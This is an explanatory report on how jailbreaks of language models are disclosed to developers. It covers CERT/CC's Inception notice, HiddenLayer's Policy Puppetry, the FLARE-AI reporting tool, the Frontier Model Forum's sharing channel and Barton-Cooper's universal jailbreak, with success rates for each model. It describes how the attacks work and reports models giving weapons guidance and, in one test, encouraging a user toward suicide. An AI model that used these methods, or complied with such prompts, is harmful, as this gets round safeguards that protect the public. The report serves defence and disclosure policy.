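The late notice probably did X little harm. OpenAI needed only five days to widen its filter after Dropbox's report in 2024, so 17 days should have been enough for X to add a filter to Grok. Even 50 days would have been too short to retrain a model. The delay would have mattered much more if the flaw had required every company to redesign something.

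CERT/CC named Copilot as open to both jailbreaks but listed no notification date or response for Microsoft. Copilot is also indented under Claude in the notice, apparently because of a stray bullet mark, so the omission could be a clerical error. CERT/CC might have warned Microsoft without recording it, or assumed that warning OpenAI was enough because Copilot relied on OpenAI's models. That assumption would have been a mistake, because Microsoft runs its own prompt filters, as it showed with Skeleton Key, and could have blocked the attacks without waiting for OpenAI.

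People who were not on the list may also have known about the jailbreaks. CERT/CC's policy allows it to share a flaw before publication with anyone it trusts who can help fix it. This can include outside experts, its sponsors and companies whose products are not vulnerable. There is no public sign that any of them leaked the jailbreaks.

### Only DeepSeek made a public statement

In its statement, DeepSeek said it considered Kuszmar's report a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", because nothing had leaked. His example apparently included text that looked like the model's "internal parameters" and its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, but DeepSeek said the model had invented this text. The company promised to keep improving the model's protections.

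DeepSeek could judge this well because it could compare the output with its real system prompt. Outsiders can't make that comparison and can misjudge such output, as Dropbox's security team did in 2023 when it mistook real training data from ChatGPT for hallucinations. But whether or not DeepSeek was right about the leak, it conceded in its statement that the attack got past the model's restrictions, as CERT/CC had reported.

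Despite this, CERT/CC's notice gives DeepSeek's status for Inception as "Not Affected", while the main text lists DeepSeek among the affected services. The status may reflect DeepSeek's view that a jailbreak is not a vulnerability. The notice also has a version that security software can read automatically. CERT/CC supports only two statuses in that version, affected and not affected, so it leaves out the companies whose status is unknown. The only company left with a status is DeepSeek, marked as not affected, although the description in the same file names DeepSeek as an example of a vulnerable service.

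The other six companies gave CERT/CC no statement to publish, but they may still have acted on the warning. Statements are voluntary, and a company that serves its own model can fix a jailbreak without announcing the fix. A public statement would mainly draw attention to the attack.

Some warnings may also have reached the wrong team. Only 18 per cent of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied explicitly mentioned AI-related risks in their disclosure policies. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that most labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google's reward programme for AI flaws covers three of four categories of prompt attack and sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. A security team that receives a jailbreak from CERT/CC may therefore treat it as someone else's responsibility.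 DeepSeek's distinction between a jailbreak and a vulnerability could have the same effect.

CERT/CC wrote that various affected companies had provided statements and had "altered services to prevent the jailbreak", but the notice includes only DeepSeek's statement, which mentions no specific change. The other companies may have described their fixes privately and declined to be quoted, in which case the claim would be accurate but readers couldn't check it. CERT/CC revised the notice on 29 April without naming the companies that had made changes. It also gave no success rates, so even a company that altered its service may only have made the jailbreaks less reliable.

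CERT/CC had published a much clearer notice three months earlier, on 30 January 2025. It described a jailbreak called Time Bandit, also found by Kuszmar, which confused ChatGPT about the historical period of a conversation. When CERT/CC tested it, ChatGPT removed the prompt for violating its policies and then answered it anyway. CERT/CC reported that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw and included a statement from the company thanking the people who disclosed it.

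Kuszmar had struggled to reach OpenAI on his own. heise online's *ChatGPT* recounts that OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, an outside platform for reporting flaws, and that the FBI and other US agencies showed no interest. A further attempt with the news site BleepingComputer also failed. CERT/CC then reached OpenAI. A coordinator can therefore get a company to read a report that it would not accept from an individual.

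OpenAI's response to the Time Bandit notice in January makes a missing contact a less likely explanation for its silence in April. It may have responded in January because that notice named only OpenAI and put its reputation at risk, whereas eight companies shared the embarrassment in April. Two notices are too few to establish this, but a coordinator could reduce the problem by asking each company to state whether the attack still works and publishing the answers side by side.

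### HiddenLayer publishes Policy Puppetry the same week

HiddenLayer, a company that sells security software for AI systems, handled a similar discovery differently. Its Policy Puppetry attack formats a request to resemble a policy file, which is structured text that sets rules for software. Models tend to treat such text as instructions that override their own. HiddenLayer combined this with role-play to produce a single prompt that worked on almost every model it tried.

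HiddenLayer reported success on 21 models from eight companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen. Three of them, all reasoning models, required small changes to the prompt. HiddenLayer gave no success rates, so the attack could have worked every time on one model and rarely on another. The requests covered weapons of mass destruction, mass violence and self-harm, which would make Policy Puppetry a universal jailbreak as well as a transferable attack.

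There is no public evidence that HiddenLayer warned any of these companies before publishing. Its own post does not mention a warning, and neither do the reports by TechSpective (24 April 2025), The Hacker News (2025) and Tangermann (*Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI*). HiddenLayer may have told some developers privately, but a security company that had warned eight of them would have had good reason to mention it.

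HiddenLayer also published complete prompt templates, although it believed that anyone with a keyboard could use them to get dangerous instructions. CERT/CC described its two jailbreaks in a few sentences and printed no prompts, which made its notice safer but less useful to outsiders. CERT/CC named only the services, while HiddenLayer identified the exact models that were vulnerable, so readers could test them again later.

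In a webinar on 8 May, summarised by sushantvema (2025), HiddenLayer's staff argued that developers could not really patch the attack. They said a company that serves its own model could block specific prompts, but retraining would take months, could break customers' applications and would probably be followed by a new attack. Developers of open-weight models could not recall existing copies. This argument is a possible defence of immediate publication, because if no fix is possible, an embargo only means that businesses learn later that they need other protection.

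The argument is strongest for companies that build products on these models. HiddenLayer advised them to check text reaching the model, including text from web pages and emails, and to limit what an AI agent can do with its tools. These companies could act on the advice at once, and most of them would not have been included in an embargo. For example, a bank whose assistant can query customer records needed to know that one prompt might take control of the assistant.

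But the businesses needed only to know how the attack worked and to have the advice, not a working template for obtaining weapons instructions. HiddenLayer also weakened its claim that the attack was unfixable. Its post promoted a product that detects such prompts, and its staff said at the webinar that a good detector could recognise the attack's general pattern instead of its exact wording. Developers could have trained similar detectors. With a few weeks' notice, they could at least have blocked the published templates and their obvious variants before anyone could use them.

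Policy Puppetry is also the closest example of a rediscovery in the CERT/CC case. Kuszmar's attack and HiddenLayer's both used fictional scenarios to weaken safeguards, and HiddenLayer published while CERT/CC's embargo was still in force. The overlap is partial, because HiddenLayer said role-play helped it find a universal prompt but was not essential. Still, attackers had used fiction against chat models for years, so CERT/CC had little reason to think a longer embargo would keep the idea secret.

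### Proposals for a coordinator built for AI

CERT/CC already offers most of what a developer needs to warn its competitors. A company that finds a flaw in its own product and suspects that others share it can anonymously ask CERT/CC to coordinate with all of them at once. A lab could use this service for a jailbreak if it worries about appearing to attack a rival or revealing that its own model failed. The lab would have to accept CERT/CC's publication policy, and the 2025 notice suggests that the lab would also have to check that CERT/CC's list of companies to notify included every affected company.

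Some specialists want an organisation designed for AI rather than a software service adapted to it. The Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent body at Carnegie Mellon, made a similar case when it set up a team for AI security incidents, saying its research showed that the AI ecosystem needed a coordination centre.

The most detailed proposal came in a 2025 paper by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy, which Longpre and Appel summarised. Anyone who finds a flaw would fill in a standard AI Flaw Report that identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. Tags would help recipients decide what to fix first and recognise flaws that are likely to transfer to other models. A central body, the Disclosure Coordination Center, would send each report to the organisations affected, including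 suppliers of training data, and eventually to the public.

For sensitive flaws, the Center would set the publication date and handle requests for more time. A company in X's position would then know where to ask for an extension, though CERT/CC already negotiates dates. The larger change is that the Center would also accept reports of harmful mental health advice and other failures that don't involve an attacker, which a software security team might turn away.

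The paper proposes legal protection for researchers along with the Center. Many companies' terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which a researcher may have to do to find a flaw. Longpre and Appel want developers to promise not to take legal action against people who follow agreed testing rules. Without such a promise, testing a jailbreak on eight services carries a legal risk with each company, so a researcher may decide to test only one service and report only to its developer.

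### How FLARE-AI sends one report to several companies

FLARE-AI is a first attempt to build part of this system. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released it as a working demonstration on 1 July 2026 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). They estimate that reporting one flaw separately to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

A report goes through the following steps:

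1. The reporter says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In that last case, FLARE-AI directs the reporter to the authorities and doesn't accept the material, since possessing it can be a crime.
2. The reporter fills in six required fields and up to 30 in total. The form shows only the questions that fit the case.
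3. FLARE-AI produces a report in a standard format that the recipients' software can read.
4. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the affected models, and the reporter chooses among developers, coordinators, government agencies and public databases of AI incidents.
5. The reporter downloads the report and can have FLARE-AI send it to the chosen recipients that accept delivery.

The format should help developers who receive a report. They told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which model and version the report concerns and how the reporter accessed it, because the same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product. Most existing forms collect only the model's name.

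FLARE-AI does not keep copies of reports, so an attacker can't steal a collection of unpatched jailbreaks from it. It also can't follow up with recipients or organise an embargo, so a reporter who wants either has to include a coordinator. According to Carnegie Mellon University, reports can go directly into VINCE, where staff from CERT/CC and its sister team for AI incidents review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, said the staff could also examine a flaw across platforms and give it a CVE ID, a catalogue number that lets different organisations refer to the same vulnerability. CERT/CC listed no CVE ID for the two jailbreaks of April 2025.

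If FLARE-AI had been fully working in March 2025, Kuszmar could have selected all eight companies and warned them on the same day. That would have removed the 33-day gap between warning the first companies and warning X, and probably the uncertainty about Microsoft. But he would have needed to know or suspect that all eight were vulnerable. If a reporter names only one model, someone else still has to test the others.

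### What depends on the developers

FLARE-AI has not yet been shown to make reporting more effective. Its creators consulted 49 people from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Some were security researchers, who used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had found before. Their feedback exposed unclear terms and missing answer options, which the team then fixed. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether more people report flaws, companies assess them faster and coordination improves.

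The paper says reporters can choose from dozens of AI developers and other recipients, but Zhu and colleagues wrote at the launch that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the rest, FLARE-AI produces a file and a list of addressees, and the reporter has to send it. Whether companies get equal notice therefore depends on which of them sign up.

The system's creators consulted Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI. The list omits DeepSeek, Microsoft, Mistral and X, which make up half of the companies that CERT/CC named in 2025. The creators acknowledge that they spoke mainly to North American and European organisations. If Chinese developers stay outside the system, a finder will have to warn them separately or let them learn of the attack on publication day.

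A company that joins still has to act on what it receives. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, and Longpre and colleagues suggest that competition discourages developers from doing so. FLARE-AI avoids this problem by letting the finder tell everyone directly, but it does not address flaws that a developer's own staff discover, like many-shot jailbreaking. Such flaws stay private unless the developer decides to report them.

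*Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between software disclosure and AI security, is more pessimistic, arguing that adapting existing processes to AI is "doomed to fail" because AI systems differ too much from ordinary software. Some of the obstacles are questions with no agreed answer, such as who owns a vulnerability. DeepSeek's response supports part of this argument, since the company and CERT/CC could not agree whether a successful jailbreak counted as a vulnerability. But "doomed" is too strong. CERT/CC reached OpenAI about Time Bandit when Kuszmar could not, and it got warnings to at least five companies on one day in March 2025 using a process designed for software.

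The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, proposed that the National Security Agency and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, receive new jailbreaks, reproduce them with variants and test them on models from across the industry. This would address the problem of companies hearing about an attack late because nobody has tried it on their models. Government testers could also run requests about biological weapons that independent researchers should not run.

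The proposal would also have the two agencies authorise publication, which is riskier. An intelligence agency may want to keep a working attack for its own use, and a researcher who disagreed with a long delay would have little recourse. CERT/CC has government sponsors too, but its policy is to publish after 45 days by default. Foreign companies might hesitate to cooperate with the National Security Agency, and the only company whose statement appears in CERT/CC's April 2025 notice was Chinese.

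## The Frontier Model Forum's private sharing channel

Six large American developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, through which they can warn one another about a jailbreak without involving CERT/CC. In March 2025, the Forum's members agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats against them and dangerous new capabilities. The Forum says members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks. It has published very little about how the channel works, and developers outside the Forum don't have access to it.

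### From single briefings to a standing agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. At first the Forum helped with individual disclosures. It recalls in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that it helped notify researchers at other firms about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published. Many-shot jailbreaking was probably one of them. But the Forum had only three members besides Anthropic in April 2024, so Anthropic must have reached some of the "many" developers it said it had briefed another way.

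With a one-off briefing, the finder has to work out each time whom to invite, what they may do with the information and whether the lawyers will object. The Forum's members spent about a year settling such questions in advance. Sharing is still voluntary, so a member that finds an attack on its rivals' models can keep it to itself.

### What members can share, and how they can use it

The agreement covers three kinds of information.

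| Category | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Possible attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking, acting autonomously |

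The Forum intends the channel for serious risks to national security and public safety. A jailbreak that helps with biological weapons clearly qualifies, but one that only produces racist jokes probably doesn't, even if it works on every model. The 2023 attack that made ChatGPT recite its training data would be a borderline case, because it broke the model's intended function but mostly exposed text that was already on the web.

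This limit makes practical sense because a vague remit can overwhelm participants with reports of little relevance to them, as the Forum warns in its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. A narrow remit also lets the Forum bring together the teams that build the defences.

Members also need some assurance that a rival won't exploit what they share. A collection of jailbreaks shows where a company's safeguards fail, and a warning about a dangerous capability may reveal how far the company has got with an unreleased model. The agreement therefore limits recipients to nine uses of shared information, all related to safety or security. If Google received a jailbreak from OpenAI, it could test Gemini with it, train a classifier to detect it or generate examples for safety training, but it couldn't use it to advertise OpenAI's weakness.

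Safety research is one of the nine uses, and researchers normally publish their results. The Forum's summary doesn't specify whether a recipient needs the finder's consent to publish, or how long it has to wait before publishing.

The Forum also wants to keep information sharing between companies separate from the reports that laws may require them to make to regulators. It argues that companies would share less if telling a competitor about a flaw triggered a duty to report it. This is plausible, but with that separation, six companies could know about a serious flaw without any public body being told.

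### What the Forum has revealed about its use

The Forum first reported results in February 2026. According to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data on requests in biology and cybersecurity that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes.

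Sharing repositories improves on sending a single prompt because a developer can test many variants on its own model. The channel can also carry material too dangerous to publish.

The Forum wrote in May that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no examples. It has not published:

- the number of reports
- how quickly members send them or respond
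- which members receive each report
- which flaws anyone fixed
- any rules on embargoes

Outsiders therefore can't tell whether all six companies contribute or one supplies most of the information. They also can't tell whether members warn each other before publishing an attack or mainly swap jailbreaks that are already known. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) described the details of the agreement's implementation and use as unclear. The 2026 documents clarified the permitted uses but none of the points above. CERT/CC published more about the timing of one disclosure in April 2025 than the Forum has published about its channel.

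Some secrecy is necessary because a detailed log could help attackers find unfixed flaws. But publishing a yearly count of reports and the typical time to a fix would not reveal any attack.

### The antitrust problem

Competitors that exchange confidential information have to worry about competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms.

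A warning alone about a jailbreak should be fairly safe under this test, because each company remains free to decide what to sell and when. The risk grows if companies attach commitments to the warning. If the largest developers had agreed in 2024 to hold back models with long context windows until they had all fixed many-shot jailbreaking, that might have been good for safety, but it would also have been an agreement among competitors to restrict output, which is especially suspect under antitrust law. An embargo on describing the attack looks much less risky because it doesn't limit what anyone can sell.

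Companies may still hold back if their lawyers are unsure. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, three months before the Forum's members signed. The agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US Regulators Plan Guide for When Business Rivals Can Share Data* (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* argues that most of the damage is invisible because companies narrow or abandon projects without anyone hearing about it. It calls for a safe harbour for sharing intelligence on cyber threats.

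It is hard to establish how much sharing this uncertainty prevents. Felstead cites a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only released models, possibly because the companies feared regulators. Ordinary commercial secrecy would explain that choice just as well. The companies set up the Forum's channel without new guidelines, though they may share less through it than they otherwise would.

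The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 might already protect some of this sharing, because it exempts exchanges of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law. Felstead sees some merit in applying it to AI safety research but thinks Congress should make the exemption explicit. Congress has had trouble keeping the existing law in force. ArcaMax reported in June 2026 that a long-term renewal had stalled, partly over objections to the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency.

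In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Banks's office (2026) describes it as a narrow safe harbour for companies that share threat information and coordinate defences in good faith. Price-fixing and monopolisation would remain illegal. A similar amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June also ruled out exchanges of price or cost information.

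The protection would be weaker than "safe harbour" suggests. According to PolicyRisk (2026), it would be an affirmative defence, so a company could still be sued and would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for security. PolicyRisk lists no votes on the bill. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, had asked Congress in June for guidance on antitrust and export control law (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). Export controls could matter more than antitrust if the Forum wanted to warn a Chinese developer.

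That autumn, AI companies overshadowed the issue with a much bigger request, for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse. Most of the antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for such agreements but thought official guidance would help.

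These objections have little force against warnings about jailbreaks, because a warning doesn't slow anyone's development. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argued that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But one of the Chamber's specialists pointed out that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. That concern does apply to a private channel that only the largest companies can use.

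### What rivals shared about distillation

The best-documented use of the channel is to detect model copying. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation.

Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher". Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes adversarial when someone collects the answers covertly, usually in breach of the developer's terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats this as a safety problem because the student can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. The student may also help attackers find jailbreaks for the teacher.

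The Forum says someone can collect useful answers by asking the teacher model to write out its reasoning on hard problems, to correct reasoning they supply, or to explain in detail how it would grade an answer. Ordinary customers also make these requests, so a single conversation can't prove that someone is collecting answers to train another model. A developer has to look for patterns across many accounts, and sharing findings with other developers could expose an operation that looks innocent at each company.

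In a memo that month, the White House encouraged this kind of cooperation by promising to share information on large distillation campaigns so that companies could coordinate against them, according to Defense One (2026). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, said the foreign groups behind the campaigns used jailbreaks and tens of thousands of proxies, which are relays that hide where a request comes from.

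The distillation case shows that close competitors will share sensitive security information when an outsider threatens them all, but it is weaker evidence that they will share jailbreaks. A company that reports a distillation campaign gets help protecting its own business without embarrassing anyone in the group. Reporting a jailbreak in its own model means admitting a failure, and if the flaw is in a rival's model, the rival gets most of the immediate benefit. The Forum's statement about jailbreak repositories is more direct evidence, though it lacks detail.

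The commercial motive could also cause legal trouble under the Senate bill. A company that shared information about distillation might struggle to prove that it acted only for security, because it would also be protecting its product from cheaper copies.

### Who hears, and who doesn't

Meserole's June testimony lists the same six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six are parties to the agreement. Every member except Meta supplied a statement for the Forum's November 2026 proposal on rating jailbreaks, but that doesn't show that Meta has left. Developers outside the Forum include Mistral, Cohere, the makers of Grok, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

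Three earlier attacks give an idea of what this membership would mean in practice.

| Attack | Affected developers in the Forum | Affected developers outside |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton Key, 2024 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Cohere, Mistral |
| Inception, 2025 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | DeepSeek, Mistral, X |
| Policy Puppetry, 2025 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral |

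A warning sent only through the Forum would have missed Mistral every time, though members that host other companies' models could still filter an attack on the copies they host.

According to its *Membership* page, the Frontier Model Forum requires evidence that a company can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a record of safety work and at least three years of financial support. These conditions are sensible for an industry body that develops safety practices, but they have little to do with who needs a warning, because a flaw can affect a company that meets none of them.

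The Forum replies that sharing depends on trust, and that companies will stop contributing if they fear it will lead to a competitive disadvantage, a regulatory penalty or a lawsuit. A small group with agreed rules is also easier to police than a large one. These are convincing reasons to share repositories of working jailbreaks only within a small group. A company might reasonably give its repository to five competitors it deals with regularly but refuse to send it to fifty. It would have particular reason to refuse a company it suspected of copying its models.

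It is unknown whether sharing with a small group leads to fewer leaks. There is no public sign of a leak from the Forum's channel, but a leaked jailbreak could circulate without anyone tracing it back. Keeping the group small also doesn't reduce the risk that an outsider will find the same attack, in which case the excluded developers will have had no time to prepare.

That also puts the public at risk, since attackers can choose the weakest model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models that FAR.AI tested. One of them, Grok 4.5, came from a developer outside the Forum, which is a reason to warn non-members too. The other, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came from Google, which has been a member since the start, so access to the channel doesn't guarantee strong defences.

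The case for sharing only among members is much weaker when a member is about to publish a specific attack, because outsiders will learn of it within weeks anyway. If the attack affects a model from an outside developer such as Mistral, that developer needs to know, and the member can warn it without giving it access to everything else that members share.

The Forum accepts that the channel should grow. In February 2026 it announced plans to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and it was still working on this in May. In June, Meserole did not name any outside participants. He urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, because trusted relationships work faster than new institutions. He runs one of those channels, but CERT/CC's success with Time Bandit supports his point.

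Until the pilot starts, a member that finds an attack can still warn outsiders itself or ask CERT/CC to do it. Members that receive the attack through the Forum may have less freedom, because the nine permitted uses don't include warning another developer. If one of these members realises that Mistral or DeepSeek has the same flaw, it may need the finder's permission to warn that company.

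## One researcher's attempt to warn every affected developer, 2025–2026

Someone outside the Frontier Model Forum who finds a jailbreak can't use the forum's channel and has to approach each developer separately. Rich Barton-Cooper, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit MATS, tried to do this with a universal jailbreak he found in September 2025. He published a redacted account in 2026, after spending most of a year trying to reach the affected companies. He reported that some developers had fixed the flaw while others kept releasing models that still had it.

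### A jailbreak from a safety research tool

In August 2025, Barton-Cooper was working on ways to detect misbehaving AI agents, and he planned to release his code. On 9 September he began to wonder whether a criminal could misuse one of the prompts in it. He needed two or three hours to turn that prompt into a jailbreak that worked reliably on one model. Within about three days he had confirmed that it worked, unchanged, on three of the four leading models of the time. The jailbreak was a template, and an attacker could insert any harmful request into it without technical skill.

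He later tested the template on 23 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot AI, xAI and Z.ai, but the results include none from OpenAI. His test set, ClearHarm, contains 179 requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. He sent each request directly and then inside the template. If a model's reasoning (the working it writes before it answers) was adjustable, he ran the test once with reasoning off or at its minimum and once with it set high. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers from 0 to 1 for how specifically and convincingly they complied, and he counted only a score of 1 as a success.

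The template succeeded on 84 to 100 per cent of requests to the nine most vulnerable models. The table gives the percentages for some of the 23 models.

| Model | Weights | Reasoning off or minimal | Reasoning high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 100 | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | Closed | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 95.5 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 34.1 | 25.1 |
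| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Closed | 15.6 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | Not tested | 11.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | 0 | 0.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | Closed | 0.6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Open | 99.4 | No reasoning mode |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 99.4 | 97.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | Open | 99.4 | 23.5 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Open | 20.1 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Open | 13.4 | 0 |

The three newer Claude models never complied with a request inside the template. The template made Claude Opus 4.6 more cautious, since it answered 15 of the requests when he sent them directly, mostly on the grounds that the information was public.

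Newer open-weight models resisted the attack better than older ones, especially with reasoning on. Kimi K3's written reasoning identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt at least 86 per cent of the time. But someone who runs their own copy can turn reasoning off, and resisting one template is weak evidence of strong safeguards. GLM-5.2 had refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that SaferAI gave it. Reasoning made a few models less safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, used it to work out a more detailed harmful answer.

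Barton-Cooper ran the full test once, with only one version of the template. He estimated that the automated grader misjudged about 1 per cent of the successes, including the only one against Muse Spark. The success rates also measure the models' willingness to answer more than the quality of their help. A biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed some of the answers from Gemini and Grok. The instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically wrong, but the models still gave extensive, actionable detail on especially dangerous topics.

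Someone who controlled a chatbot could use a variant of the template to make the model harm its users, by wrapping each innocent message in it before the model read the message. In an informal test of this, Gemini 2.5 Pro encouraged a distressed user towards suicide. Companies that offer chatbots built on other developers' models therefore have their own reason to want a warning.

### Looking for someone to tell

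Barton-Cooper began reporting the jailbreak in September 2025, through official channels and personal contacts. He has not published a list of whom he told and when, so outsiders can't compare how much notice each company got. He gave the full prompt to the affected developers he reached and offered it to any others that got in touch. Some affected companies therefore probably didn't have the prompt when he published.

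He gave the most detail about xAI (now called SpaceXAI), which makes Grok. Its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excluded problems with the model's behaviour and directed them to a safety email address. In October 2025 he sent that address screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, wrote in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that he received only an automated reply.

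They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both companies ran bounties for jailbreaks that help with weapons of mass destruction, but researchers had to apply to join. Google relied on tools inside its products, which let a user mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a form explaining why it was illegal in their country. Neither option let the user describe the method, so Google would have seen one bad answer without learning how to get hundreds more.

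FAR.AI tests unreleased models for several developers, and Gleave knows people at others. These contacts were of limited help. He said developers listened to his team but disputed how serious its findings were, set their own timetables for repairs and never guaranteed that they would act.

While Barton-Cooper was still trying to reach developers, a jailbreaker known online as Pliny independently published a prompt that used similar techniques and worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Heartbleed and the attack on OpenAI's API had also been rediscovered while they were secret. This rediscovery was even less surprising, because other people had already published every technique that Barton-Cooper combined. Developers that had missed his warning now faced attackers who could copy a closely related prompt.

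### Confirmed and probable fixes

Barton-Cooper wrote that some developers had fixed the vulnerability, but he did not name a company that had confirmed a fix. Outsiders have to infer fixes from his test results, and a model could improve for other reasons.

Grok 4 provides the best evidence of a change after release. It was among the most reliably jailbroken models when he first tried the template in autumn 2025, but in the later test it complied with only 11 per cent of requests. He also noticed a biology warning flag in Grok's visible reasoning just before it refused. He thought xAI might have fixed his jailbreak, but the company has not confirmed this, and a broader effort to improve Grok's safeguards would also explain the results.

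Anthropic's zero rates are weaker evidence that it acted on a warning, because the newer Claude models might have resisted the jailbreak anyway. According to Timm and colleagues, Anthropic began using its Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, four months before Barton-Cooper found the jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out before those defences, complied with every request.

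Meta's improvement also looks general. With reasoning on, Muse Spark 1.1 blocked all 179 requests whether or not he used the template, so its safeguards were probably reacting to the dangerous subject matter. Google's models improved from one generation to the next but did not become immune, which fits gradual progress in safety training better than a specific fix. There is no sign that DeepSeek made a fix, since V4 Pro was about as vulnerable as the older V3.2.

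One developer's fix might not work for another. Barton-Cooper removed six parts of the prompt one at a time to see which mattered. Removing the most important part lowered the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 98 percentage points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied with 47 per cent of requests. If Google had built a filter to recognise that part, an attacker could have left it out and still succeeded about half the time.

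### How well developers defend against known techniques

FAR.AI's leaderboard tests whether developers can stop attacks built from techniques that are mostly public. Timm and colleagues collected and adapted 67 such techniques, largely from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced attacker had chosen.

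Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team eliminated the weak ones in stages. For each model and subject area, such as chemical weapons, a combination first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 harmful requests, then on half of 24 new ones. The team tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in that area and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of them.

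| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one subject area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks alone by random search cost about $24. The expert mostly exploited the weaknesses that random search had found, but more effectively.

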